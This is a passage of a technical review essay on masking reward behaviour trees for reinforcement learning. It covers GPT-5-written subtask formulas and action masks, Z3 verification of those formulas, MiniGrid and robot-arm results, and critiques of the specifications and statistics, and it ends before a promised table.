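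The agent may also still be unsafe when the mask is removed. In the lava experiments of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. Agents whose shield acted as a mask at every step earned high rewards early, with only a few violations. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the system never violates its safety constraints if it starts in a state that the safety controller can handle and the agent runs together with its shield. The proof does not cover the agent alone. A safety mask therefore has to stay on during and after training, and a false block in it remains until someone finds and corrects the faulty rule.

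## Masking reward behaviour trees: a language model writes rewards and masks together

SGRL's mask for "mine iron" is the same whether the agent is far from the iron or right in front of it. In May 2026, Potteiger and colleagues described the masking reward behaviour tree, whose mask also depends on how far the agent has got with its current subtask. A single tree determines both the reward and the allowed actions, and a language model writes its task-specific parts before training. The masks are hard and have no schedule for loosening, so a false block would last throughout training. Potteiger and colleagues try to catch errors beforehand by checking the formulas with a solver.

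### What the model writes

The language model, GPT-5, splits a task into subtasks and writes four things for each:

- a completion formula, which is true when the subtask is done
- a proximity formula, which is true when the agent is close enough to the object to handle it
- an approach mask, which lists the actions for getting to the object
- a handling mask, which lists the actions for dealing with it

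For the subtask "open the yellow door", the completion formula is true when the variable for the door's state is "open" or −1. It includes −1 because a formula that accepts only "open" does not stay true later in the episode. The proximity formula requires the agent to be next to the door. The approach mask allows turning and moving forward, and the handling mask replaces "forward" with "toggle".

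These parts fill a fixed template, in which every subtask has three leaves and two control nodes that connect them. A condition leaf checks the completion formula. If the formula is false, an approach leaf runs until the proximity formula holds, and then a handling leaf runs until the subtask is complete. The root goes through the subtasks in order and stops at the first unfinished one. A tree for three subtasks has 16 nodes, including the root, and a fourth subtask brings it to 21 without changing the existing nodes.

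GPT-5's prompt contained the template, handwritten instructions, a description of the tasks, the list of actions and the variables allowed in formulas. For the standard MiniGrid tasks, the descriptions and action lists came from the official documentation. The Farama Foundation's *Locked Room* page labels "drop" and "done" as unused, so the model did not have to infer that it could leave them out.

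### How the tree sets the reward and the mask

Each leaf is a small reward machine. A condition leaf switches between "failure" and "success", and the other leaves start as "running" and can change to "success". These state changes produce the rewards and penalties.

After every action, the program re-evaluates the tree from the root and visits some of the leaves, $b_1$ to $b_e$. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, a follow-up from October, define the reward as the sum over all visited leaves. The masking version adds a rule that the mask comes from the last leaf alone:

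$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{e} r(b_j), \qquad M = \eta(b_e)$$

Here $r(b_j)$ is the reward from leaf j and $\eta(b_e)$ is the mask of the last leaf. The two rules differ because several things can change in one step, and the agent should get credit or blame for each, but it can work on only one subtask at a time.

### One episode of LockedRoom

LockedRoom is a MiniGrid task with six rooms, one of them locked. The agent sees a 7 by 7 section of a 19 by 19 grid and has 190 steps. Its mission might be to get the green key from the yellow room, unlock the green door and go to the goal. The four subtasks would be to open the yellow door, pick up the key, open the green door and reach the goal.

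The following table traces one such episode, in which the agent loses the key on the way. The masks for the key and the goal follow the pattern Potteiger and colleagues describe for all their tasks, with navigation first and then the action that handles the object.

| What has just happened | Last leaf visited | Allowed actions | Reward from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | Approach yellow door | Left, right, forward | None |
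| The agent arrives at the yellow door | Handle yellow door | Left, right, toggle | Reward for getting there |
| It opens the door | Approach key | Left, right, forward | Reward for opening it |
| It arrives next to the key | Handle key | Left, right, pick up | Reward for getting there |
| It picks up the key | Approach green door | Left, right, forward | Reward for having the key |
| The key falls onto the next square | Handle key | Left, right, pick up | Penalty for losing the key |
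| The agent picks it up again | Approach green door | Left, right, forward | Reward for having the key |
| It arrives at the green door | Handle green door | Left, right, toggle | Reward for getting there |
| It unlocks and opens the door | Approach goal | Left, right, forward | Reward for opening it |
| It reaches the goal | None | None (the episode ends) | Reward for completion |

The program needs no separate rule for dropped keys. When the key falls, the program starts again at the root. The yellow door is still open, so the program moves on to the key subtask, whose completion formula has just become false. This triggers the penalty. The key is on the next square, so the proximity formula is true and the program goes on to the handling leaf. The agent can now turn and pick up the key, but it can't walk away.

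The penalty also prevents a familiar exploit, in which an agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to collect the subtask reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward c for getting the key and a penalty p for losing it, and regains the key n steps after losing it. Discounted to the moment of the loss, losing and regaining the key adds $-p + \gamma^n c$ to the return. This sum is negative whenever p is at least c.

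The masks stop the agent from undoing most of its work. Once the yellow door is open, the approach mask for the key blocks "toggle", so the agent can't close the door again. An agent with the same rewards but no masks can close it, and has to learn from the penalty not to.

Going back to the first unfinished subtask can also cause trouble if the completion formula for the key is only "the agent has the key". If the key falls after the agent has unlocked the green door, the tree sends the agent back for a key it no longer needs, and the handling mask keeps it from walking to the goal until it has picked the key up. To avoid this, the formula would have to count the subtask as complete once the green door is open. A completion formula in this template therefore has to stay true for the rest of the episode, which is easy to overlook when describing what it means to finish a subtask.

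### Training in five task spaces

Potteiger and colleagues tested the system on five task spaces, which are families of tasks that differ in details such as the colours of doors. One of them, LockedRoom, has 36 variants. Three of the task spaces are grids in MiniGrid. The other two use a simulated robot arm, whose continuous movements the team reduced to eight actions: moving in six directions, and opening and closing the gripper.

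| Task space | Task | Subtasks | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Get a key, open a door and reach a goal | 3 | 500 |
| LockedRoom | Get a key from one room, unlock another and reach a goal | 4 | 190 |
| DroneSupplier | Take a key from one of six boxes and open one of six doors | 3 | 500 |
| PickAndPlace | Grip a block and move it to a target | 2 | 100 |
| PickAndPlace2 | The same, with two possible targets | 2 | 100 |

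Each task space came in a deterministic and a noisy version. In the noisy version, the agent drops the key, or the gripper opens by itself, with probability 0.05. If this applies at every step, an agent that carries a key for 20 steps has a 64% chance of dropping it at least once.

The agents learned with PPO and updated their policies every 2,048 steps. Potteiger and colleagues compared four variants, with four random seeds each:

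- *Task* rewards only the completed task.
- *Procedure* also rewards each subtask, but only once, and has no backtracking or masks. It imitates VLM-CaR, an earlier system in which a model that handles both images and text writes the reward code.
- *RBT* uses the tree's rewards and penalties without its masks.
- *MRBT* uses the whole tree, with masks.

The agents trained with Task had a success rate near zero throughout, so they needed some reward for partial progress. In PickAndPlace2, Procedure also stayed near zero, while both versions with the tree passed 60%. Rewarding each subtask only once was not enough there, probably because the arm often loses the block and gets no reward for picking it up again.

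The masks made the largest difference in LockedRoom, where average success was at least 80% with masks and at most 70% without them. This task space has the most subtasks, so a random agent has the most steps to get right. Valid action suppression may also have contributed, since "toggle" is useful only at doors. In a task with corridors and doors, Zabounidis and colleagues found that an unmasked agent's probability of opening a door when it could do so fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001. The RBT agent is partly protected because opening the first door earns an immediate reward, but it first has to try "toggle" there.

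These success rates come from training and count the tasks completed in each block of 2,048 steps. An agent that always runs out of time in LockedRoom has only about 11 episodes per block. The MRBT agents had their masks throughout training, so the figures do not show how well the agents could do without masks.

### When the masks held the agent back

In PickAndPlace2, agents without masks sometimes did better than agents with them. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the bias of the masks, which can keep an agent from learning a better solution. For example, a robot arm might do best by alternating small movements with closing the gripper, and a strict division between approaching and handling can rule that out. Masking is simpler for a door, because "toggle" does nothing until the agent is next to it.

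They consider the loss minimal because the standard deviations of the two variants overlap. But four runs per variant may be too few to measure the loss, so the overlap is weak evidence that it is small. An obvious test would be to loosen MRBT's masks late in training. If its success rate in PickAndPlace2 then rose to that of RBT or higher, the masks had been blocking useful actions.

### From the grid to a drone simulator

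Potteiger and colleagues also transferred the DroneSupplier policies to AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for quadcopters and other vehicles. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and reported these success rates:

| Variant | Deterministic | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Procedure | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| RBT | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| MRBT | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the noisy version, the success rate was 0.94 with masks and 0.45 without them. A hundred episodes give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at most, so the 49-point gap is not due to luck in the test episodes, though it could be due to luck in training. Procedure did more than ten times better with noise than without it, although noise should make the task harder. It even beat RBT in the noisy version, where backtracking should help most. The simplest explanation is that separate training runs produced policies of very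 different quality, and that each figure depends heavily on which policy was tested.

The transfer to the drone was also limited. The DroneSupplier grid is a slice of the AirSim neighbourhood where the drone then flew, with everything taller than 5 metres turned into a wall. AirSim has no actions for handling objects, so the drone only had to move forward and turn, while opening the box, picking up the key and opening the door still took place in MiniGrid.

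Potteiger and colleagues do not say whether the masks stayed on in AirSim. The masks could have stayed on, since MiniGrid was still tracking the objects. A success rate of 0.94 would be surprising without them, given how badly Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents did when their masks were removed. If the masks were on, 0.94 is the success rate of the policy and the tree together, and a real drone would need both, including some way to determine which formulas are true.

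### What four seeds can show

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured how many training runs such comparisons need. The test compared an agent with memory to one without in a small MiniGrid-style grid world. Both agents used the same seeds, so each seed gave one difference between them. Detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points took 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points took 11, and a gap of 5 points took 43. By the same formula, four seeds are enough to detect a gap of about 16 points.

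The numbers will differ for other tasks and algorithms, but they give a sense of scale. The gap of more than 60 points between Procedure and the tree in PickAndPlace2 is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds. In LockedRoom the masks gained at least 10 points, which four runs may or may not be able to detect. Reveron-Fonseca also used an exact test that flips the signs of the seeds' differences in every possible combination. Four seeds allow 16 combinations, so even if the masked agent wins on all four, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

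The spread between a few runs can also mislead. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs on each of two tasks agreed so closely that the estimate looked precise, but 17 more runs contradicted it. Averaged over tasks, the uncertainty interval shrank from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five, so even one or two more seeds per variant would have helped Potteiger and colleagues.

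MRBT reached consistently high success in all five task spaces, with and without noise. With four seeds for each of these ten settings, that makes 40 runs, and it is unlikely that they all went well by chance. The evidence that these masks usually let the agent learn the task is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gain over RBT.

### Tree, mask or language model?

Even with a hundred seeds, the comparison would not isolate the language model's contribution, because Procedure, RBT and MRBT all share the template that GPT-5 filled in, and no variant has a person fill it in instead. Comparing Procedure with RBT measures the value of backtracking, and comparing RBT with MRBT measures the value of masks.

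In the October follow-up, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos designed a reward tree by hand, without a language model, for a simulated attacker on a computer network. They measured the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted a critical server. Against one of two defenders, the share rose from 0.03 with the simulation's own reward to 0.65 with the tree's. Against the other, it was zero with both rewards in the original network, but when the attacker also had two new types of action, the tree's reward raised it from 0.15 to 0.60. Each figure comes from the best of four training runs, and network attacks have little in common with picking up keys. Still, a good tree can evidently produce large gains whoever writes it. The follow-up lists the need for manual design as a limitation, and GPT-5 did this work in the May system.

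The follow-up also suggests that part of the gain from masks in LockedRoom may come from information about the current stage. In the May system, the policy did not receive the active part of the tree as an input. In October, adding this input raised the attacker's average final success by 14.5% against one defender and made little difference against the other. A mask provides some of the same information, because "toggle" becomes available only when the agent is at a door that it should open. Reveron-Fonseca found a similar confound, in which 78% of a 34-point advantage that seemed to come from memory came from information about how much time had passed. Training the RBT agent with the active leaf as an extra input would separate the effect of stage information from the effect of restricting the available actions.

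How much the template contributes is also unknown, because the method was not tested without it. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, made this kind of comparison for trees that control a robot directly. Two language models wrote whole behaviour trees for 110 simulated tasks, with and without a set of handmade templates. The templates substantially improved the smaller model's success on tasks where the robot has to react to what it finds, such as searching a second place if the first is empty. The template of Potteiger and colleagues is much more restrictive. It fixes the whole shape of the tree, including the order of checks and the backtracking, so GPT-5 could not get those wrong.

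The model still had to choose the subtasks and write the formulas and masks. The masks were probably the easy part. In all five task spaces they allow navigation first and then the relevant handling action, a pattern a programmer could write in a few minutes. The formulas needed more care. GPT-5's first completion formula for the door of the key room accepted only "open", and the model added the value −1 only after Z3 had found the error.

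## What the solver proved about the behaviour trees

GPT-5 wrote each completion and proximity formula as a Python function that takes the variables of a state and a task and returns an expression for Z3. Potteiger and colleagues supplied the symbolic model of the environment and checked the formulas against five specifications. Z3 can search every run of that model up to a fixed length, including runs that no agent has tried.

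### The five specifications

Let $C^i_t$ mean that the completion formula of subtask i is true at step t, $P^i_t$ that its proximity formula is true at step t, and $g_t$ that the whole task is complete at step t. A run τ has H states, numbered from 0 to H − 1. The task is m, for example a particular choice of door and key colours. The large ∧ and ∨ join statements about all the steps with "and" and "or", and ∃ᴺ means that N different runs exist.

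| Specification | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completion correctness | In every run that ends with the task complete, the completion formula was true at some step | $\forall \tau, m:\ g_{H-1} \Rightarrow \bigvee_{t=0}^{H-1} C^i_t$ |
| Completion non-triviality | There are N runs in which the completion formula is never true | $\exists^N \tau, m:\ \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-1} \neg C^i_t$ |
| Proximity correctness | In every run, if the completion formula becomes true, the proximity formula was true one step earlier | $\forall \tau, m:\ \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-2} \left[(\neg C^i_t \wedge C^i_{t+1}) \Rightarrow P^i_t\right]$ |
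| Proximity non-triviality | There are N runs in which the proximity formula is never true | $\exists^N \tau, m:\ \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-1} \neg P^i_t$ |
| Persistence | There are N runs in which, if the task is complete at the end, no completion formula ever went from true to false | $\exists^N \tau, m:\ g_{H-1} \Rightarrow \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-2} \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} (C^i_t \Rightarrow C^i_{t+1})$ |

Z3 checks a statement about every run by searching for a run that breaks it, but to check that N runs exist, it only has to produce N runs with different initial states.

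Completion correctness ensures that the tree registers each subtask on the way to the goal. A formula that is always true would pass this check, so there is a separate check for non-triviality. Proximity correctness ensures that the tree has switched from approaching an object to handling it before the subtask ends. Persistence is meant to show that an agent can collect every subtask reward without a penalty.

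The checks catch more errors together than any one of them does alone. Suppose GPT-5 had written "the agent is next to the yellow door" as the completion formula for opening that door. Completion correctness would hold because every successful run passes the door, and non-triviality would hold because an agent can stay away from it. But proximity correctness would fail, because one step before an agent arrives next to the door, it is two squares away and the proximity formula is still false.

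### From a failed check to a new prompt

When a check fails, the program sends GPT-5 a debug prompt with the faulty formula and a description of the failure. For the two correctness specifications, the prompt also includes a counterexample, which is a run and a task that together break the rule. Persistence fails when Z3 cannot find enough suitable runs, so no single run can serve as a counterexample, and the prompt instead includes the first subtask whose formula did not stay true. GPT-5 then revises the formula and Z3 checks it again. Potteiger and colleagues describe two repairs made this way.

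### The agent in the doorway

In LockedRoom, GPT-5's first completion formula for the key room's door accepted only the state "open". The environment gives an object the value −1 when it is missing or hidden, and an agent standing in a doorway hides the door. The agent has to enter that doorway to get the key, so the formula turned false in every run that completed the task. The formula therefore failed the persistence check, and GPT-5 added −1 to the accepted values.

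Z3 found this error before any training. Uncorrected, it could have done more than misplace a few penalties. The proximity formula that Potteiger and colleagues print for this subtask is true if the agent is next to the door or if the door is hidden. Combined with the first draft of the completion formula, it would have treated an agent in the doorway as standing in front of a door it still had to open. The handling mask would then have allowed only left, right and toggle. With no door ahead to toggle and no way to step forward, the agent would have stayed in the doorway until time ran out.

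The repaired formula also has the intended meaning, because only the agent can hide a door in the full grid, and it can stand in a doorway only if the door is open. The formula would fail if someone computed the facts from the agent's 7 by 7 view and gave unseen doors the value −1 as well, because a door would then count as open before the agent had found it. Z3 could detect this only if the symbolic environment model had the same limited view.

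### The wider distance threshold

The other repair was in PickAndPlace2, the robot-arm task with two targets. Z3 found a run in which the block reached the target even though the proximity formula had been false one step earlier. GPT-5 increased the formula's distance thresholds, and the check passed.

"Near" has no exact meaning, but the template uses it to switch masks before the subtask ends. The task counts as complete when the block is within 5 cm of the target. Suppose the proximity formula measures the block's distance from the target and one action can move the block by up to d cm. A single action can then complete the task from up to 5 + d cm away. A smaller threshold leaves out some of these positions, so widening it to 5 + d cm corrects a real error.

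But the check would also have accepted a much larger threshold. Making the proximity formula true in more states can never break proximity correctness. Only proximity non-triviality limits the threshold, and it does so loosely, because Z3 can satisfy it with runs in which the arm stays far from the target. Passing therefore shows that the threshold is no longer too small, but not that it is the right size.

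If the proximity formula for the yellow door in LockedRoom became true two squares from the door instead of one, for example, all five checks should still pass. The completion formula would be the same, proximity correctness would be easier to satisfy, and in many runs the agent would never come within two squares of the door. But the mask would remove "forward" while an approaching agent was still two squares away, where "toggle" cannot reach the door, and the agent would be stuck.

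Whether GPT-5's repair corrected the meaning therefore depends on how far it widened the threshold and on whether the arm could still move freely under the handling mask. The masked agents usually succeeded in training, so the repair did not generally leave them stuck. Agents without masks sometimes did better, and one reason could be that the masked agents switched to the handling mask too early. Training with several thresholds would show whether this was the case.

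Solver feedback in program verification is one-sided in the same way. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% contained nothing about the method's result. Another, for a method that swaps upper and lower case, required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

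To remedy this, Misu and colleagues separately scored whether each part of a specification is too strict or too loose, which shows a model how to change it. With these scores as feedback, three coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on held-out tests. A similar score for the behaviour trees would count the states in which the proximity formula is true but the handling mask contains nothing useful.

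### Vacuity, or passing for the wrong reason

The persistence specification, as printed, also has a flaw. It requires N runs in which, if the task is complete at the end, every completion formula stayed true. A run that never completes the task satisfies this, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so a run in which the agent only turns in circles would count as evidence of persistence.

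Logicians say that such a specification holds vacuously. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. A formula is vacuous if some part of it makes no difference to whether it holds. When that part occurs only once, one can test for this by replacing it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checking whether the formula still holds. If we replace the part after the arrow in the persistence specification with "false", the formula can be satisfied by N runs that do not complete the task. Such runs are easy to find, so the part about persistence had no effect.

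The remedy is to replace the arrow with "and":

$$\exists^N \tau, m:\ g_{H-1} \wedge \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-2} \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} (C^i_t \Rightarrow C^i_{t+1})$$

Now every example has to complete the task. Z3 probably checked something like this version. Under the printed version, GPT-5's first door formula would have passed, since Z3 could have returned N runs that never reach the goal. Potteiger and colleagues report that it failed, so their code presumably requires the task to be complete, though this would need to be checked against the code. If so, the persistence check also shows that some runs in the model complete the task within the time allowed. Without such runs, completion correctness would hold vacuously.

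The formula for proximity correctness needs a similar correction, so the table above adds a pair of square brackets. Without them, a reader could take the "and" over all steps to cover only the condition. The condition would then require the completion formula to go from false to true at every step, which is impossible in a run of more than two states, so every proximity formula would pass. The counterexample in PickAndPlace2 shows that the code does not use that reading.

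Gurfinkel and Chechik cite researchers at IBM who found in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

Contradictory assumptions also get past reviewers of machine-written logic. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals from a reference work on mathematical functions. A translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but two of the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed. The project now replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still succeeds. The same test would take little work for behaviour trees, because it only means running Z3 again on a slightly changed formula.

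### Runs of 25 steps

Potteiger and colleagues argue for using a solver because it covers runs that no demonstrator would show. In their example, an expert in LockedRoom always drops the key after opening the locked door. Every recording of this expert would violate persistence, and the program would send a correct formula to GPT-5 for repair. The solver, Z3, can find runs in which the agent keeps the key until it reaches the goal.

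This coverage is limited to runs of a fixed length. Potteiger and colleagues set H to 25, so each run has 25 states and the 24 actions between them. Training episodes can be far longer, with limits of 100 to 500 steps. The solver's technique, bounded model checking, is good at finding errors. But it proves that there are none only if the bound reaches the completeness threshold, as *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* explains. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes this threshold as a number of steps within which a violation must occur if any exists.

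Finding a useful threshold is hard. For a rule about single states, the number of states the system can reach is a safe threshold, because a shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice. A 19 by 19 grid has 361 squares and the agent can face four ways, so there are up to 1,444 combinations of position and direction. Six doors that can each be open or shut raise the limit to 92,416, before counting the positions of the key. The true threshold is probably far lower, but there is no evidence that it is 25.

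The bound matters more for some specifications than for others. Completion correctness covers only runs that have completed the task by the 25th state, which in LockedRoom limits it to layouts where the key, the locked door and the goal are all close together. The formulas refer to colours and distances, so a formula that works in a compact layout will probably work in a larger one, but Z3 has not proved this.

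Proximity correctness concerns only two neighbouring states, so Z3 could prove it for runs of any length by starting from any valid state, whether or not an agent can reach it in 24 actions, and checking a single action. This would produce some false alarms from states that never occur. The two non-triviality checks and persistence only require that examples exist, so short examples are enough.

### The model behind the proof

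The symbolic environment model for MiniGrid matches the rules of the game exactly, but it is deterministic, whereas in half of the training experiments the agent could lose the key by accident at any time. The proofs about every run may still cover many of these situations, since an agent in MiniGrid can drop the key on purpose. The persistence check does not cover them, because runs in which nothing goes wrong are enough to pass it. A completion formula consisting only of "the agent has the key" would pass all five checks, even though it would send the agent back for the key if the agent lost it after opening the last door.

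The model of the robot arm simplifies the physics. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, for a proof about every run to carry over from a model to the real system, the model must be able to match everything the real system can do. If a block can slide further in one action in the simulator than in the model, it may reach the target from outside the widened threshold, and the proof would not apply.

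The condition is reversed for specifications that claim some runs exist, because a run that Z3 finds in the model is useful only if the real system can produce it too. A model that allows runs the real system can't produce is safe for the two correctness specifications, but it may supply impossible examples for the other three. A model that leaves out real runs has the opposite weakness, since it may miss violations of the correctness specifications.

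### Run times and the timeout rule

The checks were fast enough to repeat after every revision. The longest, completion correctness for the subtask "pick up the key" in DroneSupplier, took 476 seconds. Persistence took 438 seconds in LockedRoom, and most of the other checks took less than a minute. The reported times add up to about 28 minutes for the 17 checks in LockedRoom and about 3 minutes for the 13 in DoorKey. LockedRoom and DroneSupplier took longer because they have more task variants.

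The program would have counted a check as passed if Z3 found no counterexample within 900 seconds. No check took that long, so this rule did not affect the results. Potteiger and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a violation which is hard to find should rarely disturb training. That is doubtful, because a search can be slow for reasons unrelated to how often an error occurs. For example, they told GPT-5 to avoid certain distance formulas because these can slow Z3 down considerably in tasks with continuous positions. An error in such a formula might affect every episode and still take Z3 more than 900 seconds to find. In a larger environment, reporting a timeout as "unknown" would be safer.

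### The masks, which no specification mentions

All five specifications are about the completion and proximity formulas. If GPT-5 had left "toggle" out of the handling mask for the door, Z3 would have returned the same results, and the agent could never have opened the door. Z3 also did not check the order of the subtasks, because reordering them changes none of the specifications. A tree that put opening the green door before getting the key would pass, but it would keep the agent at a locked door with only left, right and toggle available.

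What is missing is a check that some run using only allowed actions completes the task. Let i be the first subtask whose completion formula is false at step t. The set of allowed actions $M_t$ is the handling mask of subtask i if $P^i_t$ is true, and its approach mask otherwise. If $a_t$ is the action at step t, the check is

$$\exists \tau, m:\ g_{H-1} \wedge \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-2} a_t \in M_t$$

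The symbolic environment model already describes what each action does, so this adds only one condition per step. It would catch the missing "toggle" and the wrong order of subtasks.

The check would not necessarily catch the proximity threshold of two squares. Z3 chooses the layout, so it could start the agent right beside the yellow door, where "toggle" works. The agent could then finish the task, even though it would get stuck from almost any other starting position. The check therefore has to cover more than one favourable run.

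Control theorists call the stronger property non-blocking. In supervisory control, a controller called a supervisor restricts a system by disabling some of its actions, much as a mask does. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) defines a system as non-blocking if it can still reach a goal state from every state it can get into under the restrictions. A mask with the wide threshold fails this test, because the agent can get to the square two steps from the door and cannot reach the goal from there. Checking this property is harder than checking that one successful run exists, because every reachable state must have a path to a goal. For a single MiniGrid layout, though, an ordinary search through the states would probably be enough.

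A non-blocking mask can still force the agent into a long detour. Claessen and colleagues also describe minimally restrictive controllers, meaning no other controller with the same guarantee leaves more states reachable. This standard would be useful for the robot arm, where the masks may exclude better ways of moving the block.

The check should also cover accidents such as a falling key. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) applies supervisory control to reinforcement learning and treats such accidents as actions that the supervisor cannot disable. In its example, one robot delivers items to a buffer that holds one item, and another robot empties the buffer. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. If it picks one up while the buffer is full and the other robot then breaks down,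 it may miss the deadline whatever it does. The remedy is to let it pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

Raman and colleagues test for such problems before training. If an accident can follow a permitted sequence of actions, the rule must also permit the sequence with the accident added. Otherwise no supervisor can enforce the rule as written, but the theory gives the closest rule that a supervisor can enforce. The same approach applied to the trees would let the key fall at any point and test whether the masks still leave a way to finish.

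Training later provided some of this evidence. The masked agents' high success rate in LockedRoom shows that the masks leave the task solvable in most layouts. But getting this evidence takes a whole training run, and the success rate alone can't show whether the remaining failures came from dead ends in the masks or from agents that hadn't learned the task well enough.

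## Starting from demonstrations: drafts that a language model revises

The solver's checks need a symbolic model of the environment, and for many tasks nobody has written one. For such tasks, Potteiger and colleagues propose testing the formulas against recorded demonstrations instead, and using an expert's actions to produce a first draft of the masks, which the language model then revises. Other researchers have combined demonstrations with language models to produce temporal-logic formulas and automata, and their experiments give a better idea of which errors a demonstration can correct.

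### From an expert's actions to a mask

An expert policy completes the task several times, finishing the subtasks in order. At each step, the program uses the tree's formulas to work out which leaf is active and adds the expert's action to that leaf's set. These sets are the first masks, which the language model then revises.

In LockedRoom, an expert might walk along the corridor until beside the yellow door, turn towards it and toggle it. After several runs, the mask for the approach leaf would allow left, right and forward, and the mask for the handling leaf would allow left, right and toggle. GPT-5 wrote the same two masks from scratch.

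If an expert never drops the key, the masks produced from its demonstrations don't allow "drop". This is harmless in the standard LockedRoom, where there is only one key and the agent doesn't need to carry anything else. But suppose a variant places a second key, of the wrong colour, next to the right one. The expert always picks up the right key, so it still never uses "drop". A learning agent will sometimes pick up the wrong key, and since a MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, it then has to drop that key before it can take the other. The mask prevents this necessary action, which is a false block.

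To restore "drop", the language model would need to know that the agent carries one object at a time, that some variants have a second key, and that a learner makes mistakes the expert doesn't. The recorded set contains none of this. An action can be missing from the set because it is useless or because the expert never needed it.

Noise can cause the same problem in the standard task. Potteiger and colleagues' expert is designed for the deterministic version, where the key never falls by accident. If the expert always lines up with the key before taking its last step, the handling set for the key contains only "pick up". In the noisy version, the key may fall onto a square beside the agent. The agent would then have to turn to reach it, but the mask forbids turning. A language model could correct this draft if it were told in its prompt where keys can fall.

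One advantage of seeded masks is that they allow every action the expert took, at the leaf where the expert took it. In the deterministic version, an agent can therefore repeat the recorded runs, so the masks leave a way to finish the task in the layouts where those runs were recorded. None of the five solver checks established this. It remains true if the language model only adds allowed actions. If the model removes any, someone has to check the recorded runs against the new masks.

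The method also depends on the formulas, because they determine which leaf gets credit for an action. Suppose the expert opens the green door, turns left, drops the key and walks to the goal. If the completion formula for the key is "the agent has the key", the tree returns to the key subtask when the expert drops the key. The expert's steps towards the goal then count as actions for fetching the key, and the mask for approaching the goal contains only "left" and "drop", so an agent that kept its key could not walk through the open door. Potteiger and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expert completes the subtasks one after another.

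They report no experiment comparing seeded masks with masks written from scratch, so it is unknown whether the draft helps. The draft would probably have made little difference in their five task spaces, where GPT-5's own masks already follow a simple pattern.

### Ten expert runs and ten random runs

Potteiger and colleagues propose testing the formulas on recorded runs, without a solver. Completion correctness, proximity correctness and persistence must hold in all ten runs of an expert. The two non-triviality checks use ten runs of a random policy, which they assume does badly at the task, and the formula must stay false throughout every run.

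Expert runs avoid some of the solver's weaknesses. They last as long as the task takes, without a limit of 25 states, and they all complete the task, so the persistence check can't pass vacuously. They would have exposed the error in GPT-5's first formula for the yellow door, because every expert has to walk through the doorway. But ten runs can easily miss a rare error. They might have missed the narrow distance threshold in PickAndPlace2, which causes a violation only if the block's last movement starts outside it.

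The random runs can also reject a correct formula. An agent that wanders around LockedRoom for long enough may reach the yellow door, and the proximity formula will then correctly be true. Short random runs reduce this risk and still reject a formula that is always true, since a single state is enough to detect it.

The expert that always drops the key after opening the locked door would fail the persistence check in all ten runs. Potteiger and colleagues count this as a false alarm and recommend recording several experts with different strategies.

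In this case, though, the alarm would be useful because it would reveal that "the agent has the key" is a poor completion formula, a flaw that the solver's checks miss. Changing the formula to "the agent has the key or the green door is open" would pass the test and stop the tree from sending the agent back for a key it no longer needs.

### Formulas from demonstrations and an explanation

A successful run can show that a specification is too strict, when it forbids something the expert did, but not that it is too loose. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, point out that the smallest formula consistent with any set of good runs is "true", which permits everything. One remedy in their survey is to search for the most specific formula up to a given size.

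Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, add a written explanation instead. Their tool, Janaka, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the demonstrations and the explanation and writes five LTL formulas.
2. The program scores how well each formula fits the demonstrations, and returns the best one if its score is above a threshold.
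3. Otherwise, it combines the best formulas into one tree of operators and symbols, and replaces each node with a blank with probability 0.2.
4. Gurobi, an optimisation solver, fills in the blanks to get the highest score, subject to constraints that tie the formula to the demonstrations.

Gupta and colleagues tested Janaka on 17 formulas. For each formula, they generated demonstrations by a random walk through an equivalent automaton and wrote a story to explain it. They judged 16 of the 17 final formulas adequate, and the solver, Gurobi, had improved 12 of GPT-4's drafts. GPT-4 produced hardly anything useful without the explanation. When Gurobi had no draft from GPT-4, it found no useful formula before the time limit. Adding demonstrations to the explanation improved GPT-4's own formulas in ten cases and left them equally good in three.

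The following table shows five of the cases under one of the tool's two scoring methods. People graded the formulas on a five-point scale, and the results are for the highest-graded formula.

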